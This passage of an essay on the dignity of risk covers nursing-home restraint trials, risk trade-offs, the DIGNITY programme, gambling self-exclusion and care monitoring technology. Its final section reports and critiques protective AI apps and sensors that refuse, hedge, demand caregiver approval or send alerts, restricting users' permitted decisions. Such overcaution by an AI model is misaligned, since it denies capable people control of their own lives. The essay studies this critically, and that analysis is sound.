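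Restraint trials address the question more directly, because researchers try to reduce a restriction and then count the injuries. Physical restraints include belts, tables fixed in front of chairs, and rails on both sides of a bed. They are used mainly to prevent falls. *Short-term effects of an educational intervention on physical restraint use* cites a Dutch finding that 80 percent of restrained nursing home residents were restrained for this reason. It also cites American research in which restraints were not associated with a lower risk of falls.

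In 30 German nursing homes, the proportion of residents under restraint ranged from 4 to 59 percent, according to *Evaluation of an evidence-based guidance on the reduction of physical restraints*. Residents' needs are unlikely to vary that much between homes, so staff habits probably explain much of the difference.

Köpke and colleagues tried to change those habits. They randomly assigned 36 nursing homes, a few of them units of one large home, to two groups. In one group, all nurses could attend an information session, selected nurses had extra training, and relatives and guardians received written material. The other group received brochures and a short presentation. At the start, just over 30 percent of residents were restrained. After six months, 22.6 percent were restrained in the homes with the programme and 29.1 percent in the others.

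Falls did not increase. Over the six months, 23.1 percent of residents in the programme homes fell at least once and 1.4 percent had a fracture from a fall, compared with 26.1 percent and 1.9 percent in the other homes. Neither difference was statistically significant. Prescriptions of psychotropic drugs did not differ significantly either, so there was no sign that staff had replaced belts with sedatives.

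Abraham, Kupfer and colleagues had less encouraging results in a larger trial, *Implementation of a multicomponent intervention to prevent physical restraints in nursing homes*, which tested an updated version of the programme and a shorter one in 120 German homes with 12,245 residents. After a year, and after adjustment for starting levels, restraint was 2.0 percentage points lower with the updated version and 2.5 points lower with the shorter one than in the comparison homes, but chance could explain both differences. Falls, fractures and quality of life did not differ significantly.

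Cochrane's *Interventions for preventing and reducing the use of physical restraints*, a review of research up to August 2022, covers 11 studies with 19,003 participants. Programmes that changed a home's policies as well as training its staff probably reduced the number of people restrained by 14 percent, which Newswise's *Supportive managers reduce care home restraint use* gives as a drop from 274 to 236 residents per 1,000. They probably reduced the number restrained with belts by 46 percent. The review found little or no effect on falls or injuries from falls, but rated this evidence low-certainty. Several of the reviewers ran the German trials.

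These results are good evidence that a home can use fewer restraints without a large rise in falls, but they are much weaker evidence about what will happen to a particular resident. In Köpke's trial, restraint use differed between the two groups by only 6.5 residents in every 100. If each of those residents became 20 percentage points more likely to fall, the proportion of all residents who fell would rise by only 1.3 points, which the trial was too imprecise to detect. Its results were compatible with anything from a 9.4-point decrease in that proportion to a 3.5-point increase. Staff probably also began by freeing the residents they thought least likely to fall. In an earlier German trial that followed only residents already under restraint, a higher percentage fell in the homes that were trying to free them, though the difference was not statistically significant.

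The benefits of freedom are just as hard to detect in such trials. Cochrane reports one study in which these programmes made little or no difference to quality of life, and this result deserves to be taken as seriously as the one on falls. But if only a few residents in every hundred are freed from restraint belts, the average for the whole home will barely reflect how much better those few feel.

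Restraints might plausibly fail to prevent falls because, as Cochrane explains, people who spend more time immobile may walk less well and so become more likely to fall. They also face a greater risk of pressure ulcers and incontinence, and the restraint itself sometimes injures them.

### A break-even calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how to compare the two harms on one scale. Margaret, who is 84, walks to the garden of her care home every afternoon. If she goes alone, her risk of a serious fall is 10 percent a year. If she may go only when a staff member is free to walk with her, which on many days means not at all, her risk is 7 percent a year. A serious fall would on average take away 0.4 of a good year, counting the pain, the lost mobility and the chance of dying. A good year is one that Margaret herself would call good.

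The benefit of the restriction is the risk it removes multiplied by the cost of a fall:

(0.10 − 0.07) × 0.4 = 0.012 of a good year, or about four days.

So the restriction makes Margaret better off only if a year of it harms her less than losing four good days would. It must make her days less than 1.2 percent worse, which is like losing about eleven minutes from fifteen waking hours.

This limit is surprisingly low because the restriction prevents so few falls. Of 100 residents like Margaret, ten would have a serious fall during the year without it, and seven would with it. All 100 would lose their afternoon walks, but only three would avoid a fall. The other 97 would get nothing in return, except perhaps peace of mind.

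The limit changes with the assumptions:

| What changes | Risk removed | Cost of a serious fall | Most the restriction may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 points | 0.4 of a year | 4.4 days |
| Margaret has a horror of hospitals | 3 points | 0.8 of a year | 8.8 days |
| Margaret minds a fall less than most people | 3 points | 0.2 of a year | 2.2 days |
| Escorts prevent half as many falls | 1.5 points | 0.4 of a year | 2.2 days |
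| Escorts prevent no falls | 0 points | 0.4 of a year | Nothing |

The last row matters because of the restraint trials. A home that is unsure whether a restriction prevents any falls should not enter three percentage points as a known fact.

How much Margaret values each outcome matters even more. If the garden is the best part of her day, and losing it makes each day 5 percent worse, she loses the equivalent of 18 good days a year to save four. The restriction would be worthwhile only if she thought a serious fall was as bad as losing 20 months of good life. Some people might think that, for instance if a fall would mean leaving a husband who lives in the same home. KK, who accepted the danger of dying alone at home, plainly did not. A resident who enjoys a carer's company and seldom goes out may lose nothing by having an escort, in which case even a small reduction in risk is a gain.

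Outsiders easily get these weights wrong, because the things people care about can look trivial. *Wishes and Needs of Nursing Home Residents* quotes a resident waiting for a swallowing test "so that I could eat bread". A form that lists choking and pneumonia as risks would probably not list eating bread as a benefit. The simplest remedy is to ask the person. Margaret could say how many days of life she would give up to keep a year of walks. If she can't answer, her past may help. She went out on icy pavements at 75, so she presumably didn't put safety first.

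The calculation should also cover more than the first year. Suppose that sitting indoors weakens Margaret's legs, so that her risk in the second year is 11 percent even with an escort, when it would have stayed at 10 percent if she had kept walking. The restriction then lowers her risk by three percentage points in the first year and raises it by one in the second. Its total benefit falls to 0.008 of a good year, or about three days, which has to be weighed against two years of lost afternoons.

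The home has its own interest in preventing a fall, which may bring a complaint or a lawsuit. If a manager counts these harms to the home as harms to Margaret, he will overstate how much the restriction benefits her. If he wants to restrict her to protect the home, he should say so. He should also compare the restriction with precautions that limit her less, such as a handrail on the path or a sensor that alerts staff when she goes out.

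### What the calculation leaves out

Suppose instead that an escort would leave Margaret six days a year better off. She has capacity, understands the figures and still wants to walk alone. Someone who defends her right to decide would say that the six days do not entitle anybody to stop her, because the calculation treats her refusal as just one more harm that a larger benefit can outweigh.

The calculation can also miss harm that Margaret no longer feels. After a year indoors, she may have lost interest in the garden and say she is happy in her chair. The measured harm of the restriction then drops almost to zero, so the restriction seems justified because it has changed what she wants. If dignity is a status and not only a feeling, as Perske sometimes implied, a survey of residents' feelings will not detect its loss.

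Another problem is that the 10 percent figure is an average. It may be right for residents in general and quite wrong for one who walks steadily. One complaint that Bradshaw and colleagues collected was that homes made residents obey the same rules "regardless of their capabilities". A resident with a 2 percent risk could fairly object that she is losing her walks because other residents are less steady.

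These objections don't remove the need to estimate harm. A right to decide gives no guidance to a guardian choosing for a man who cannot decide. Even for people with capacity, most defenders of the right accept that a great enough danger can override it, so they need some idea of how great the danger is. Margaret may also want the figures, since she could reasonably change her mind if she learned that her risk was 30 percent rather than 10.

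Weighing the harms is most useful for arguing against a restriction. If, by the home's own figures, keeping Margaret indoors does her more harm than it prevents, the manager can't justify it as being for her good, and she can go out without anyone first settling whether rights can be outweighed. If the same figures suggest she would be better off with an escort, he has a good argument to put to her, but she may still prefer to go alone.

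## Deciding how far to step in

Margaret's manager can do more than either let her walk alone or keep her indoors. He could tell her how many residents have fallen on the path, ask why she prefers to go alone, or put up a handrail. Public health officials use a scale for such choices called the intervention ladder. As the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Nuffield Council response to consultation on mandating calorie labelling* shows, its top rung is eliminating choice, for example by isolating patients with infectious diseases. A ladder for one person's decision might have eight rungs:

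| Response | What it costs the person | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | A little time, and perhaps some peace of mind | They may not know something that bears on the decision |
| Ask for reasons | Some privacy | The choice is surprising, or the answer may suggest a safer way to get the same thing |
| Warn | Pressure, which grows with each repetition | They seem to underrate a serious danger |
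| Make the risk safer | Some convenience, enjoyment or privacy | The precaution removes much of the danger and little of what they value, and they agree to it |
| Delay | Time, and sometimes the opportunity itself | The harm would be hard to undo, and waiting could settle a real doubt |
| Tell someone else | Privacy, and perhaps trust | They agree, or somebody is in serious danger and the other person can help |
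| Restrict | Part of the choice | They cannot make the decision, someone is controlling them, or they endanger others, and milder steps have failed |
| Override | The whole decision | The same grounds, when grave harm is close and nothing less would prevent it |

The order is only approximate. Margaret might mind a phone call to her daughter far more than waiting a day.

The less intrusive steps can achieve a lot. In *Patient safety and the dignity of risk*, published in Hospital News, the clinical ethicist Andria Bianchi describes Mr D, a 78-year-old who lived alone in a three-storey house. He fell down the stairs one night on his way to the washroom and broke his hip. The rehabilitation team advised him to install grab bars in the washroom and use a walker. He had used both in hospital, but he said he would not live "this way" at home. Bianchi suggests checking that his refusal is capable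 and informed, exploring his reasons and other options, and making sure he knows what to do if he changes his mind. If his reason is that he hates having hospital equipment in his house, he might still accept a better light on the landing, which would also do more than grab bars to prevent another fall on the stairs.

HSE's *Sensible risk assessment in care settings*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives examples of making risky activities safer. A young person with learning disabilities could be scalded by a full kettle, so the home provides a dispenser that heats one cup at a time. A man with Alzheimer's disease starts to forget the way back from the shop where he buys his newspaper, so the shopkeeper agrees to remind him each time. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) criticises the Nuffield ladder for assuming that people are most autonomous when others leave them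 alone, and proposes a two-sided ladder on which some interventions add to autonomy. The dispenser does this, because without it the young person could not safely make tea. But even helpful precautions can have drawbacks. The shopkeeper now knows about the man's illness, which is a reason to ask the man before making such an arrangement.

### What should decide the response

Severity and likelihood determine how much a response could achieve, as in the calculation about Margaret's walks. Reversibility matters most when deciding whether to delay. If a woman wants to give up her council flat and move in with a man she met last month, she may never get the flat back, and waiting a fortnight would do her little harm. But a man with three months to live who wants to see the sea loses a lot if his carers take three weeks to assess the trip.

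Doubt about whether a choice is voluntary justifies temporary steps that could resolve it, such as the short travel ban on X, but not keeping a restriction in place once the answer is clear. Harm to others is a separate ground for stepping in, because preventing it is not paternalism. I Advance Senior Care's *Person-centered care and resident choice* gives the example of a care home resident who wants to drive again. Staff may refuse, but they can offer to have someone else drive her where she wants to go.

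*Risk Management During the Transition From Hospital to Home* looked at how patients with dementia, their caregivers and professionals judge risks. They tended to accept a risk that fitted the way the person had always lived and seemed good for their well-being and sense of identity. They tended to reject one when a serious accident seemed very likely or had already happened, especially if they doubted the person's judgment. Past habits are good evidence that a choice is the person's own, but someone who has spent forty years in an institution has had little chance to form habits of their own. Carers who relied on habit alone would therefore give the least freedom to people who have already had very little.

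When a person makes an informed, voluntary choice that endangers only themselves, others should normally do no more than warn them, offer help and take precautions the person accepts. They may go further to prevent a catastrophe as senseless as Tom's. When a person cannot make the decision, carers may restrict them, but only as much and for as long as the danger requires.

### The DIGNITY programme

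Nursing home staff have to make these judgments in the middle of a shift, often about residents with dementia. Behrens, Van Haitsma and colleagues (2026), in *Community-engaged intervention mapping for developing the DIGNITY program*, describe a procedure to help them when a resident wants something they consider risky, such as going outside alone. It builds on an earlier care-planning process from a task force funded by the Rothschild Foundation, which I Advance Senior Care sets out in six steps:

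1. Staff find out exactly what the resident wants by talking to her, watching her and reading her history. They repeat it back to check that they have understood.
2. They discuss with her what might happen if they help her and what might happen if they prevent her, including the good results of each.
3. They look for a way to do what she wants with less danger, or for a similar activity. If it would put others in significant danger, they refuse and explain why.
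4. They write a care plan, with help from the care workers who see her most.
5. They watch how the plan affects her and revise it if her wishes change.
6. A quality team looks for patterns across the home, such as residents whose requests staff routinely refuse.

Step 2 makes staff consider the harm of a restriction, which care homes seldom record. Behrens and colleagues thought the earlier process still lacked a method for assessing risk, including how taking a risk affects quality of life. *DIGNITY* (Ryan, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists the programme's tools, including a worksheet on risks and their impact, a "Personal Risk Portfolio" and a tool for assessing decision-making capacity. Staff get an hour of in-person training and six hour-long coaching sessions online. An ombudsman who saw the draft warned that people easily assume somebody else is responsible. Another adviser wanted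 a "component zero", in which the administrator names a person to lead each part.

The team tested DIGNITY for 12 weeks in four rural nursing homes in Pennsylvania. They randomly assigned each home to DIGNITY or to a comparison programme, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Pilot Testing Decision Making in Aging and Dementia for Autonomy Program* lists as training in infection control. Eligible residents had dementia and a stated preference that staff considered risky. *Demonstrating Feasibility of the DIGNITY Intervention for Delivery in Rural Nursing Home* (Kitt-Lewis, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports recruiting 54 staff and 57 residents. Penn State's *Behrens honored with national innovation award for dementia care program* puts enrolment at 52 of each.

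Staff rated the programme acceptable, appropriate and feasible, and 83 percent of them stayed in the study. Residents' satisfaction with how well staff met their preferences differed significantly between the two groups (p = .04), and Penn State reports that the DIGNITY residents were more satisfied. It also reports that their anxiety, mood and appetite improved and that staff were more willing to honour risky preferences, though the team urged caution about the staff results because the sample was small.

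The satisfaction result also needs caution, for much the same reason as Langer and Rodin's. With only four homes, one unusually good manager could have produced the difference, and the researchers used an ordinary t-test, which does not allow for this. The published summaries also give no count of falls or injuries. The pilot therefore shows that homes can run the programme, but not that residents did more of what they wanted without coming to more harm.

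### Two residents who want to share a bed

Nursing home staff and regulators told the DIGNITY team that wishes for intimacy were especially hard to handle. Madrigal, Roman Jones and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the programme with such a case in *DIGNITY*. A resident with dementia wants to sleep beside another resident with dementia, and staff think this is risky. *DIGNITY* suggests assessing whether she can understand, appreciate and reason about this particular choice, which is separate from whether a court has declared her legally incompetent.

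Staff would first have to find out what one resident, here called Alice, wants, since company at night carries different risks from sex. They would also need to know whether she recognises the other resident, Frank, or mistakes him for her late husband, and whether she can tell him to stop. They must then ask the same questions about Frank. The dignity of risk can support letting Alice take risks with her own welfare, but not with Frank's. If he freezes when she gets into bed with him, or seems not to know who she is, staff should keep them apart at night, however much she wants his company.

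Suppose instead that both of them understand and want it. The remaining physical danger may be little more than two frail people falling out of a narrow bed, which a wider bed would make less likely. Madrigal and colleagues also mention staff discomfort and stigma about sex in old age as obstacles. Staff can test their own motives by asking whether they would object if Alice and Frank were married to each other. If Frank has a wife elsewhere, he may be wronging her, but she is no more entitled to ask the home to enforce his fidelity than she was to ask the neighbours when he was fifty.

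The case is hardest if Frank is plainly content but cannot explain what he is agreeing to. His contentment might be enough for the two of them to nap side by side in the lounge, but it is not enough for sex, because a mistake would gravely wrong him and he might be unable to report it. Staff would also need to check again every few weeks, since either of the two may lose the ability to agree or refuse as the dementia progresses.

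### Limits people set for themselves

A person can also ask others in advance to stop her. British gambling businesses must by law let customers exclude themselves, according to the Primary Care Gambling Service's *Self-Exclusion*. One registration with GAMSTOP, a free service, covers every online gambling company licensed in Great Britain. Joining is far easier than leaving. Signing up takes a few minutes and the exclusion starts within 24 hours, according to GAMSTOP's *Before you start*. GAMSTOP's *History* says that people choose a minimum of six months, one year or five years and cannot cancel during that time. Afterwards the exclusion continues until they phone to end it.

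People who choose a five-year exclusion can also have it renew automatically up to four times. Under GAMSTOP's *Privacy Policy*, they can turn off automatic renewal only in the last six months of each term. Someone who joined at 30 and never turned it off would stay excluded until at least 55.

Suppose Dan excludes himself from gambling for five years after losing his savings to it, and two years later he wants to be let back in. Like the woman who asked her sister to hold her bank cards, he signed up so that this request would be refused. But he now has to live with the rule, and he may know something he did not know then, such as that he has recovered. If earlier decisions always prevailed, nobody could abandon a bad resolution. The definition of paternalism does not settle the matter either, because Dan consented when he signed up but does not consent now.

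GAMSTOP cannot easily tell whether Dan has recovered or just wants to win his money back at two in the morning, and if he hasn't recovered, he would soon learn what to say. Holding him to his earlier decision would deprive him of the occasional online bet if he has recovered, but releasing him could lead him to lose his home if he hasn't. That difference is a good reason to hold him to it. The same reasoning is a poor basis for holding someone to a promise to stay in a care home, because a mistake could deprive her of years of the life she now wants. An advance limit has the strongest claim to be enforced when the person set it for exactly this situation, it doesn't restrict the rest of their life, and it has an end date. A bank that holds a suspicious payment usually has no such instruction from its customer, so it needs another justification.

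### Defensive practice and what carers are liable for

Carers may step in more than they should because they want to protect themselves. *Risky Preferences* (Behrens, Van Haitsma and colleagues, 2020) reports on focus groups with 27 nursing staff and sums up their attitude as "pervasive risk avoidance". All of them worked in homes that inspectors had cited for 6 to 12 health problems, which may have made them more nervous than most. In *Perceptions and experiences of risk management by managers of residential aged care*, a study from Hunan, China, some managers admitted that their homes turned away older people with infectious diseases or mental health conditions, and a home's own records will not show what happened to the people it refused.

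Defensive practice is easiest to recognise when staff cite safety without naming an injury, apply one rule to everybody, or impose a restriction without a review date. Their notes will list the dangers of an outing but none of its benefits.

The law requires less of carers than many of them fear. Under the English law of negligence, they must take reasonable care, but they don't have to guarantee that nobody will get hurt. According to Leeds City Council's *Managing health and safety in care homes*, the largest prosecutions follow when someone knew about a risk but did nothing, and a person was harmed. In its example, inspectors pointed out an unlocked door at the top of a concrete staircase, and several days later a resident fell down the stairs and died. The fines totalled almost half a million pounds. No resident had chosen that danger or gained anything from it, and a lock would have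 removed it. Margaret's walk differs in each of these respects, provided the home has dealt with hazards such as loose paving.

HSE says it will support decisions to allow everyday activities if the provider has assessed the risk properly, taken sensible precautions, written them down and reviewed them as necessary. This reassurance does not give providers immunity. In England, the Care Quality Commission, not HSE, regulates patient safety at the providers registered with it, and a record of discussions is little use if a necessary precaution, such as a handrail, was never put in place. A resident's consent also doesn't protect a home from other people's claims. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, warns that fellow residents may sue over injuries allegedly caused by someone with dementia.

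Restricting people carries some legal risk too. Leeds City Council notes that the harm carers must avoid includes psychological and emotional harm, so a home that confined Margaret needlessly could in principle breach its duty of care. That kind of harm is harder to prove than a broken hip, though.

Training can make staff more confident. *Dignity of Risk Education With Healthcare Staff* (Murray, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) reports this result from a survey of more than 200 people after workshops in Nova Scotia. Only about 30 percent of participants replied, and the most enthusiastic may have been more likely to reply. The researchers concluded that managers also have to support the change.

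### Neglect excused as respect for choice

Carers can also do too little in the name of respecting a person's choices. When an adult with care needs dies or suffers serious harm and agencies may have failed to work together, English safeguarding boards commission a review. The Local Government Association's *Second national analysis of Safeguarding Adult Reviews* covers 652 of these reviews, concerning 861 people, 82 percent of whom had died. Self-neglect, such as not eating, washing or accepting treatment, featured in 60 percent of the reviews, up from 45 percent in the previous analysis. Workers sometimes assumed that people living in dreadful conditions had chosen their "lifestyle", and a "culture of resignation" set in. Of the 229 reviews studied closely, 58 percent found fault with the attention paid to mental capacity and 44 percent found too little professional curiosity.

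Because boards review cases that went wrong, these figures show how leaving people alone can end badly, but not how often it does. Arrowsmith and Catherall, in *Self-neglect and capacity*, found that workers sometimes presumed capacity when there were clear signs that they should assess it. On average, only 37 percent of staff in English local authorities had completed training in the Mental Capacity Act. Councils must also make enquiries when they have reasonable cause to suspect that an adult with care needs is at risk of neglect and cannot protect himself because of those needs. An enquiry takes no decision away from him, so respect for his choices does not justify skipping it.

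Suppose Colin, who lives among rotting food, refuses a cleaner. A worker who writes "his choice" and closes the file has not found out why he refused. Colin may be ashamed, or the last cleaner may have thrown out his late wife's letters. In the study of patients going home from hospital, people's willingness to accept services depended greatly on their past experiences, and some did not want strangers in the house. Neglect usually shows in records like Colin's, where nobody asked for a reason, offered an alternative or went back.

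The disability movement can fairly say it never meant this. Nirje's club members and the deaf lathe workers had to learn how to handle the risks they took. On this view, risk has to come with support, and a man who can choose only between squalor and a service he dreads has very little choice. Nova Scotia Health's *Dignity of risk* applies the idea to older people, recommending that carers try adapting an activity before taking it away, for instance by fitting a stove sensor or having someone look in after cooking.

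This is a good reply to the charge of neglect, but it means the dignity of risk takes more work to respect than a simple right to be left alone. Colin may also turn down every offer, and weekly visits, even from a kind social worker, can start to put pressure on him. If he has capacity and endangers nobody else, she should eventually visit less often, while making sure he knows how to reach her.

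### Rescue after a chosen risk

Suppose Mr D goes home without the walker and falls again. He still has a claim to other people's help, even though he knew the danger and they will have to pay for the ambulance and the operation. Accepting the risk of falling did not mean agreeing to be left on the floor, though he can no longer complain that the hospital should have stopped him. Even KK, who said she would die on the floor if it came to that, had a lifeline and used it.

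Practical reasons also support keeping the claim to rescue. An ambulance crew cannot investigate how voluntary a choice was before lifting someone off the stairs. And if people lost their right to rescue whenever they made a risky choice, only the reckless would dare to use their freedom, and frail people would have the least freedom because they need rescuing most often.

The better objection is that people who must rescue Mr D have a stake in what he does. That stake entitles them to ask for simple precautions, such as wearing an alarm pendant or leaving a key with a neighbour, but not to keep him out of his own house, because an occasional rescue is a small burden compared with the loss of his home. The duty to rescue also has limits, since rescuers need not risk their lives for a climber who ignored a storm warning, and a person with capacity may refuse help when it arrives.

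Behrens and colleagues use the term "risk repair" for action that compensates for a danger someone is exposed to. It can begin before anything goes wrong. For Mr D, it might mean arranging the pendant on the day he leaves hospital. If he falls, the staff should offer the walker and the grab bars again, without first making him admit they were right.

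## AI that watches over people who need care

The alarm pendant suggested for Mr D works only when he presses it. Many newer devices call for help on their own, and some send reports even when nothing has gone wrong. These devices are examples of protective AI, meaning AI systems that warn, delay, refuse, report or block to keep their users from harm. In care, they mostly report. An alert about how a woman spent the night can change what she does the next night because other people now know what she did, even though the alert doesn't forbid anything.

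### What the devices do

*A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia*, the plan for a pilot study, describes two typical systems. CogvisAI is a wall-mounted 3D sensor that sends an alarm when the person in the room falls or leaves. Sensara tracks activity with eight small sensors in places such as the toilet, the kitchen and the hall. Its software learns a person's routine over two weeks, then notifies caregivers through a phone app if something seems wrong.

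The monitoring options in a Canadian trial, *Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies’ Influence on Home Care Clients’ Ability to Stay*, included cameras, pressure mats for the bed or the base of the toilet, contact sensors on fridges and cupboards, and a medication sensor. In *Effect of a Smart Clothes–Assisted Care System for Persons Living With Dementia*, people wore a sensor vest 24 hours a day for six months while nurses followed the data and advised their families. Location trackers send relatives the position of a watch or phone. Their appeal is understandable, since about 60 percent of people with dementia wander, according to Serban, Horrocks and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring night‐time safety in households with dementia using ambient sensing technologies*. Apps remind people to take their pills, and chatbots answer health questions, lead memory exercises and keep people company.

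Some of these products use machine learning, while others only compare a reading with a fixed limit, but either kind can take a choice away from the person.

### From the sensor to the relative

Suppose Irene, who is 79 and has early dementia, lives alone and sleeps badly. At three in the morning she often goes into her garden to listen to the owls. Her son lives an hour away. An alert about her passes through six stages, and she can lose some control at each.

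1. A contact sensor registers that the back door opened at 3.04. It records nothing about the owls, so her reason is missing from the start.
2. Software compares the event with her routine. If the two weeks of learning fell when she had a cold and stayed in bed, her usual habit will look abnormal. Any new habit will look abnormal too, however sensible it is.
3. The event crosses a threshold that somebody else chose. In *IoT-Based Intervention and Home Support to Address Frailty-Related Vulnerability and Well-Being*, a project with older people in rural areas, the first thresholds came from each person's routine and caregivers then adjusted them. Irene may not know that a threshold exists.
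4. The alert waits for someone to be on duty. *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* describes a prototype that produced 4,719 alerts and delivered them only in office hours, so that news of a Saturday night arrived on Monday at nine. By then it is too late to rescue anyone, but the alert still tells other people how she spent her weekend.
5. The alert goes to whoever is on the list. The prototype notified the older person as well as a supporter and a health worker. With CogvisAI, a caregiver's account holds the settings for who hears about what.
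6. Her son reads "unusual night activity" and starts phoning every evening. Carers interviewed for *Dementia family carers’ needs and wants for technological solutions* all feared accidents, but frequent checking calls could make the person with dementia feel patronised. Irene stays indoors to avoid the calls.

Nobody has told Irene that she may not go out, so she has no decision to appeal against.

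False alarms make this more likely. Suppose Irene has a bad fall once in two years, and her system detects 90 percent of bad falls but also raises a false alarm on 2 percent of days. Over two years she can expect about 15 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so about 94 percent of her alarms will be false. Her son cannot tell which alarms are real, so he has to respond to them all. Joseph's *Designing for dignity* (2025) describes a woman in a Californian pilot study whose fall detector kept bringing social services to her door unannounced. The system made her feel watched and powerless, and it was eventually switched off.

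Alarms may also fail to prevent falls. The review *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention* cites a meta-analysis and a later randomised trial in which heavy use of bed and chair alarms did not reduce falls in hospital. It lists disturbed sleep, lost dignity and a feeling of restriction among the alarms' drawbacks. In another review, *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls*, staff spoke of "helicoptering" around frustrated patients, although some care home staff said that alarms let them keep their distance until someone needed help.

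### Safeguards in apps and chatbots

Apps that talk to their users can restrict them more directly. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment, which was mild in 22 cases, moderate in 12 and severe in 11. They interviewed 31 of these people, and 14 caregivers spoke for the rest. About half of the 45 had used assistants that answer medical questions, 28 had used health-management apps, 15 had used conversational memory or reasoning exercises, and 12 had used companion chatbots. The researchers coded the interviews line by line and identified five mechanisms meant to make such software accessible to people with cognitive impairment:

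| Mechanism | What the software does | One user's experience |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability constraint | Gives hedged or general answers, or declines risky requests | A man who asked whether his dizziness was serious got several possibilities and advice to contact a doctor |
| Human oversight embedding | Brings in a relative or clinician before the user can act | A man could not change the time of a reminder without a second person's face scan |
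| Cognitive engagement maintenance | Prompts the user to remember or reason before giving an answer | A man who had mislaid his medicine retraced his steps with the help of questions |
| Human–AI relationship regulation | Interrupts long chats and suggests other activities or company | A man who loved chatting with AI joked that "the robot will actually push me away" |
| Risk transparency and control | Discloses recording and risks, and offers settings that users or caregivers can change | A woman obeyed a warning that she did not fully understand |

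In Meng and colleagues' analysis, cognitive engagement helps people think for themselves, while the other four mechanisms make the software safer by limiting what it does or what the user can do alone.

Many users saw some good in the safeguards, but almost all of those with mild impairment and many with moderate impairment also ran into conflicts with them. One woman complained that accessibility features had become barriers, because tasks she could once do alone now took many steps and other people's help. The man with the locked reminder wanted to chat with AI "like a normal person" and found the constant care suffocating. The man who had asked about his dizziness trusted the app more because it gave no diagnosis, but he resented having to consult his family about things he could decide himself, saying, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity."

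Accounts of people with severe impairment contained almost no such complaints. Their caregivers valued the safeguards, and one physician was glad when a system indicated uncertainty. Meng and colleagues conclude that protections that help people with severe impairment can restrict people with mild impairment. They do not treat the lack of complaints as proof that the design works. People with severe impairment used the software less and wanted simpler things from it, and relatives often pressed the buttons for them. Some may have been unable to notice a restriction or object to it. "She just does whatever she's told," one relative said. But people can also genuinely adapt. A man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him angry but was now "just right for me".

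The evidence is much weaker for severe impairment than for mild impairment. All 11 people with severe impairment were represented only by proxies, so the study shows that their caregivers liked the safeguards, not that the people themselves benefited. Some of the proxies were doctors who saw the person mainly in a clinic. The paper's text lists seven doctors and seven relatives, but its table lists six doctors and eight relatives.

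Other limits affect the whole study. People with poor memories had to recall how an app had behaved, and the researchers had no usage logs to check their accounts against. The interview guide listed refusals to answer, requests for confirmation and reminders of risk as prompts, which may have helped those themes emerge, although the researchers say they did not use the guide to code the answers. They interviewed each person only once, so they compared people at different stages instead of following anyone's decline. These limits do little to weaken the complaints from people with mild impairment, who were describing their own frustration.

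However, severity of impairment is too crude a basis for choosing safeguards. The man with the dizziness had two different opinions because he was thinking of two different decisions, though his level of impairment was the same. English law assesses capacity decision by decision for the same reason. Someone who needs help to judge a symptom may still be able to decide when a reminder should ring, and requiring a face scan for every change of settings ignores this difference.

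### Directing one's life or being managed

In *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults' Autonomy in Community Smart Care*, Huang (2026) asked whether older people still feel in charge of their lives when software takes a larger part in their care. Huang first interviewed 15 residents of a community in Hangzhou, China, then wrote questionnaires using their phrases, such as "it feels like there are always eyes in the house".

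An experiment followed, with 233 usable responses from people aged 60 or over. Each person read one of two descriptions at random. In the high-intensity version, a system continuously collected information, issued reminders and risk alerts, and shaped the care that followed. In the low-intensity version, it mainly recorded and displayed information, and the older person discussed what to do with community staff. Readers then rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7:

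| Feeling | Low intensity | High intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Being in charge of one's own care and daily life | 4.06 | 3.66 |
| Having decisions taken over by the system | 4.13 | 4.43 |
| Being watched | 3.95 | 4.27 |

All three differences were statistically significant but not large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random reader of the low-intensity version would feel more in charge than a random reader of the other version about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if the descriptions made no difference. The readers were also only imagining what it would be like to live with the service.

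The two versions differed in more than automation, because people discussed what to do only in the low-intensity one. Readers may have objected more to the lack of conversation than to the algorithm. If so, a provider could keep its sensors and restore much of the lost autonomy by discussing the results with the person.

Huang then surveyed 298 people in Hangzhou and Ningbo who had used or encountered such services in the past year. Those who saw more algorithmic involvement in their care felt less in charge. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived involvement went with a fall of about a third of a standard deviation in autonomy (β = −0.356). Feelings of being replaced and watched statistically accounted for most of this link. But the survey was done at one point in time, so it cannot show which came first. Frail people may get more monitoring and also have less control over their days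 for other reasons, and Huang's main analysis adjusted for age, gender and education but not health.

Digital literacy seemed to help with feeling replaced but not with feeling watched. Algorithmic involvement was strongly linked to a sense of being replaced among people with low digital literacy (a slope of 0.56), and the link was less than half as strong among those with high literacy (0.24). Literacy did not significantly weaken the link with feeling watched. Chance could explain the difference between these two results, but a real difference would make sense, because someone who understands how an alert works can treat it as a suggestion, while a camera still sees her however well she understands it.

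### How protection becomes excessive

Designers may build in too much protection because of how they picture old people. *Paternalistic AI*, Voinea's summary for the Uehiro Oxford Institute of a paper with Tenzin Wangmo and Constantin Vica, begins with a 30-year-old taking a long bath after work. Alarms go off because sensors have alerted the family that the bath is taking too long. A smartwatch then warns against a glass of wine and threatens to notify the family and doctor. Most people would find this intolerable at 30, and Voinea asks whether it is any less paternalistic at 80.

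Voinea, Wangmo and Vica trace the double standard to a stereotype of older people as likeable but forgetful and fragile. The stereotype arouses pity and a wish to help, and it enters products through designers' beliefs or the data. A good way to expose this prejudice is to imagine a user of a different age who faces the same risk. An 80-year-old who has twice fainted in the bath should be compared with a 30-year-old who has seizures, not with a healthy one. That 30-year-old might well want a bath alarm but would expect to choose who receives its alerts. The warning about the wine, however, would be an intrusion at any age.

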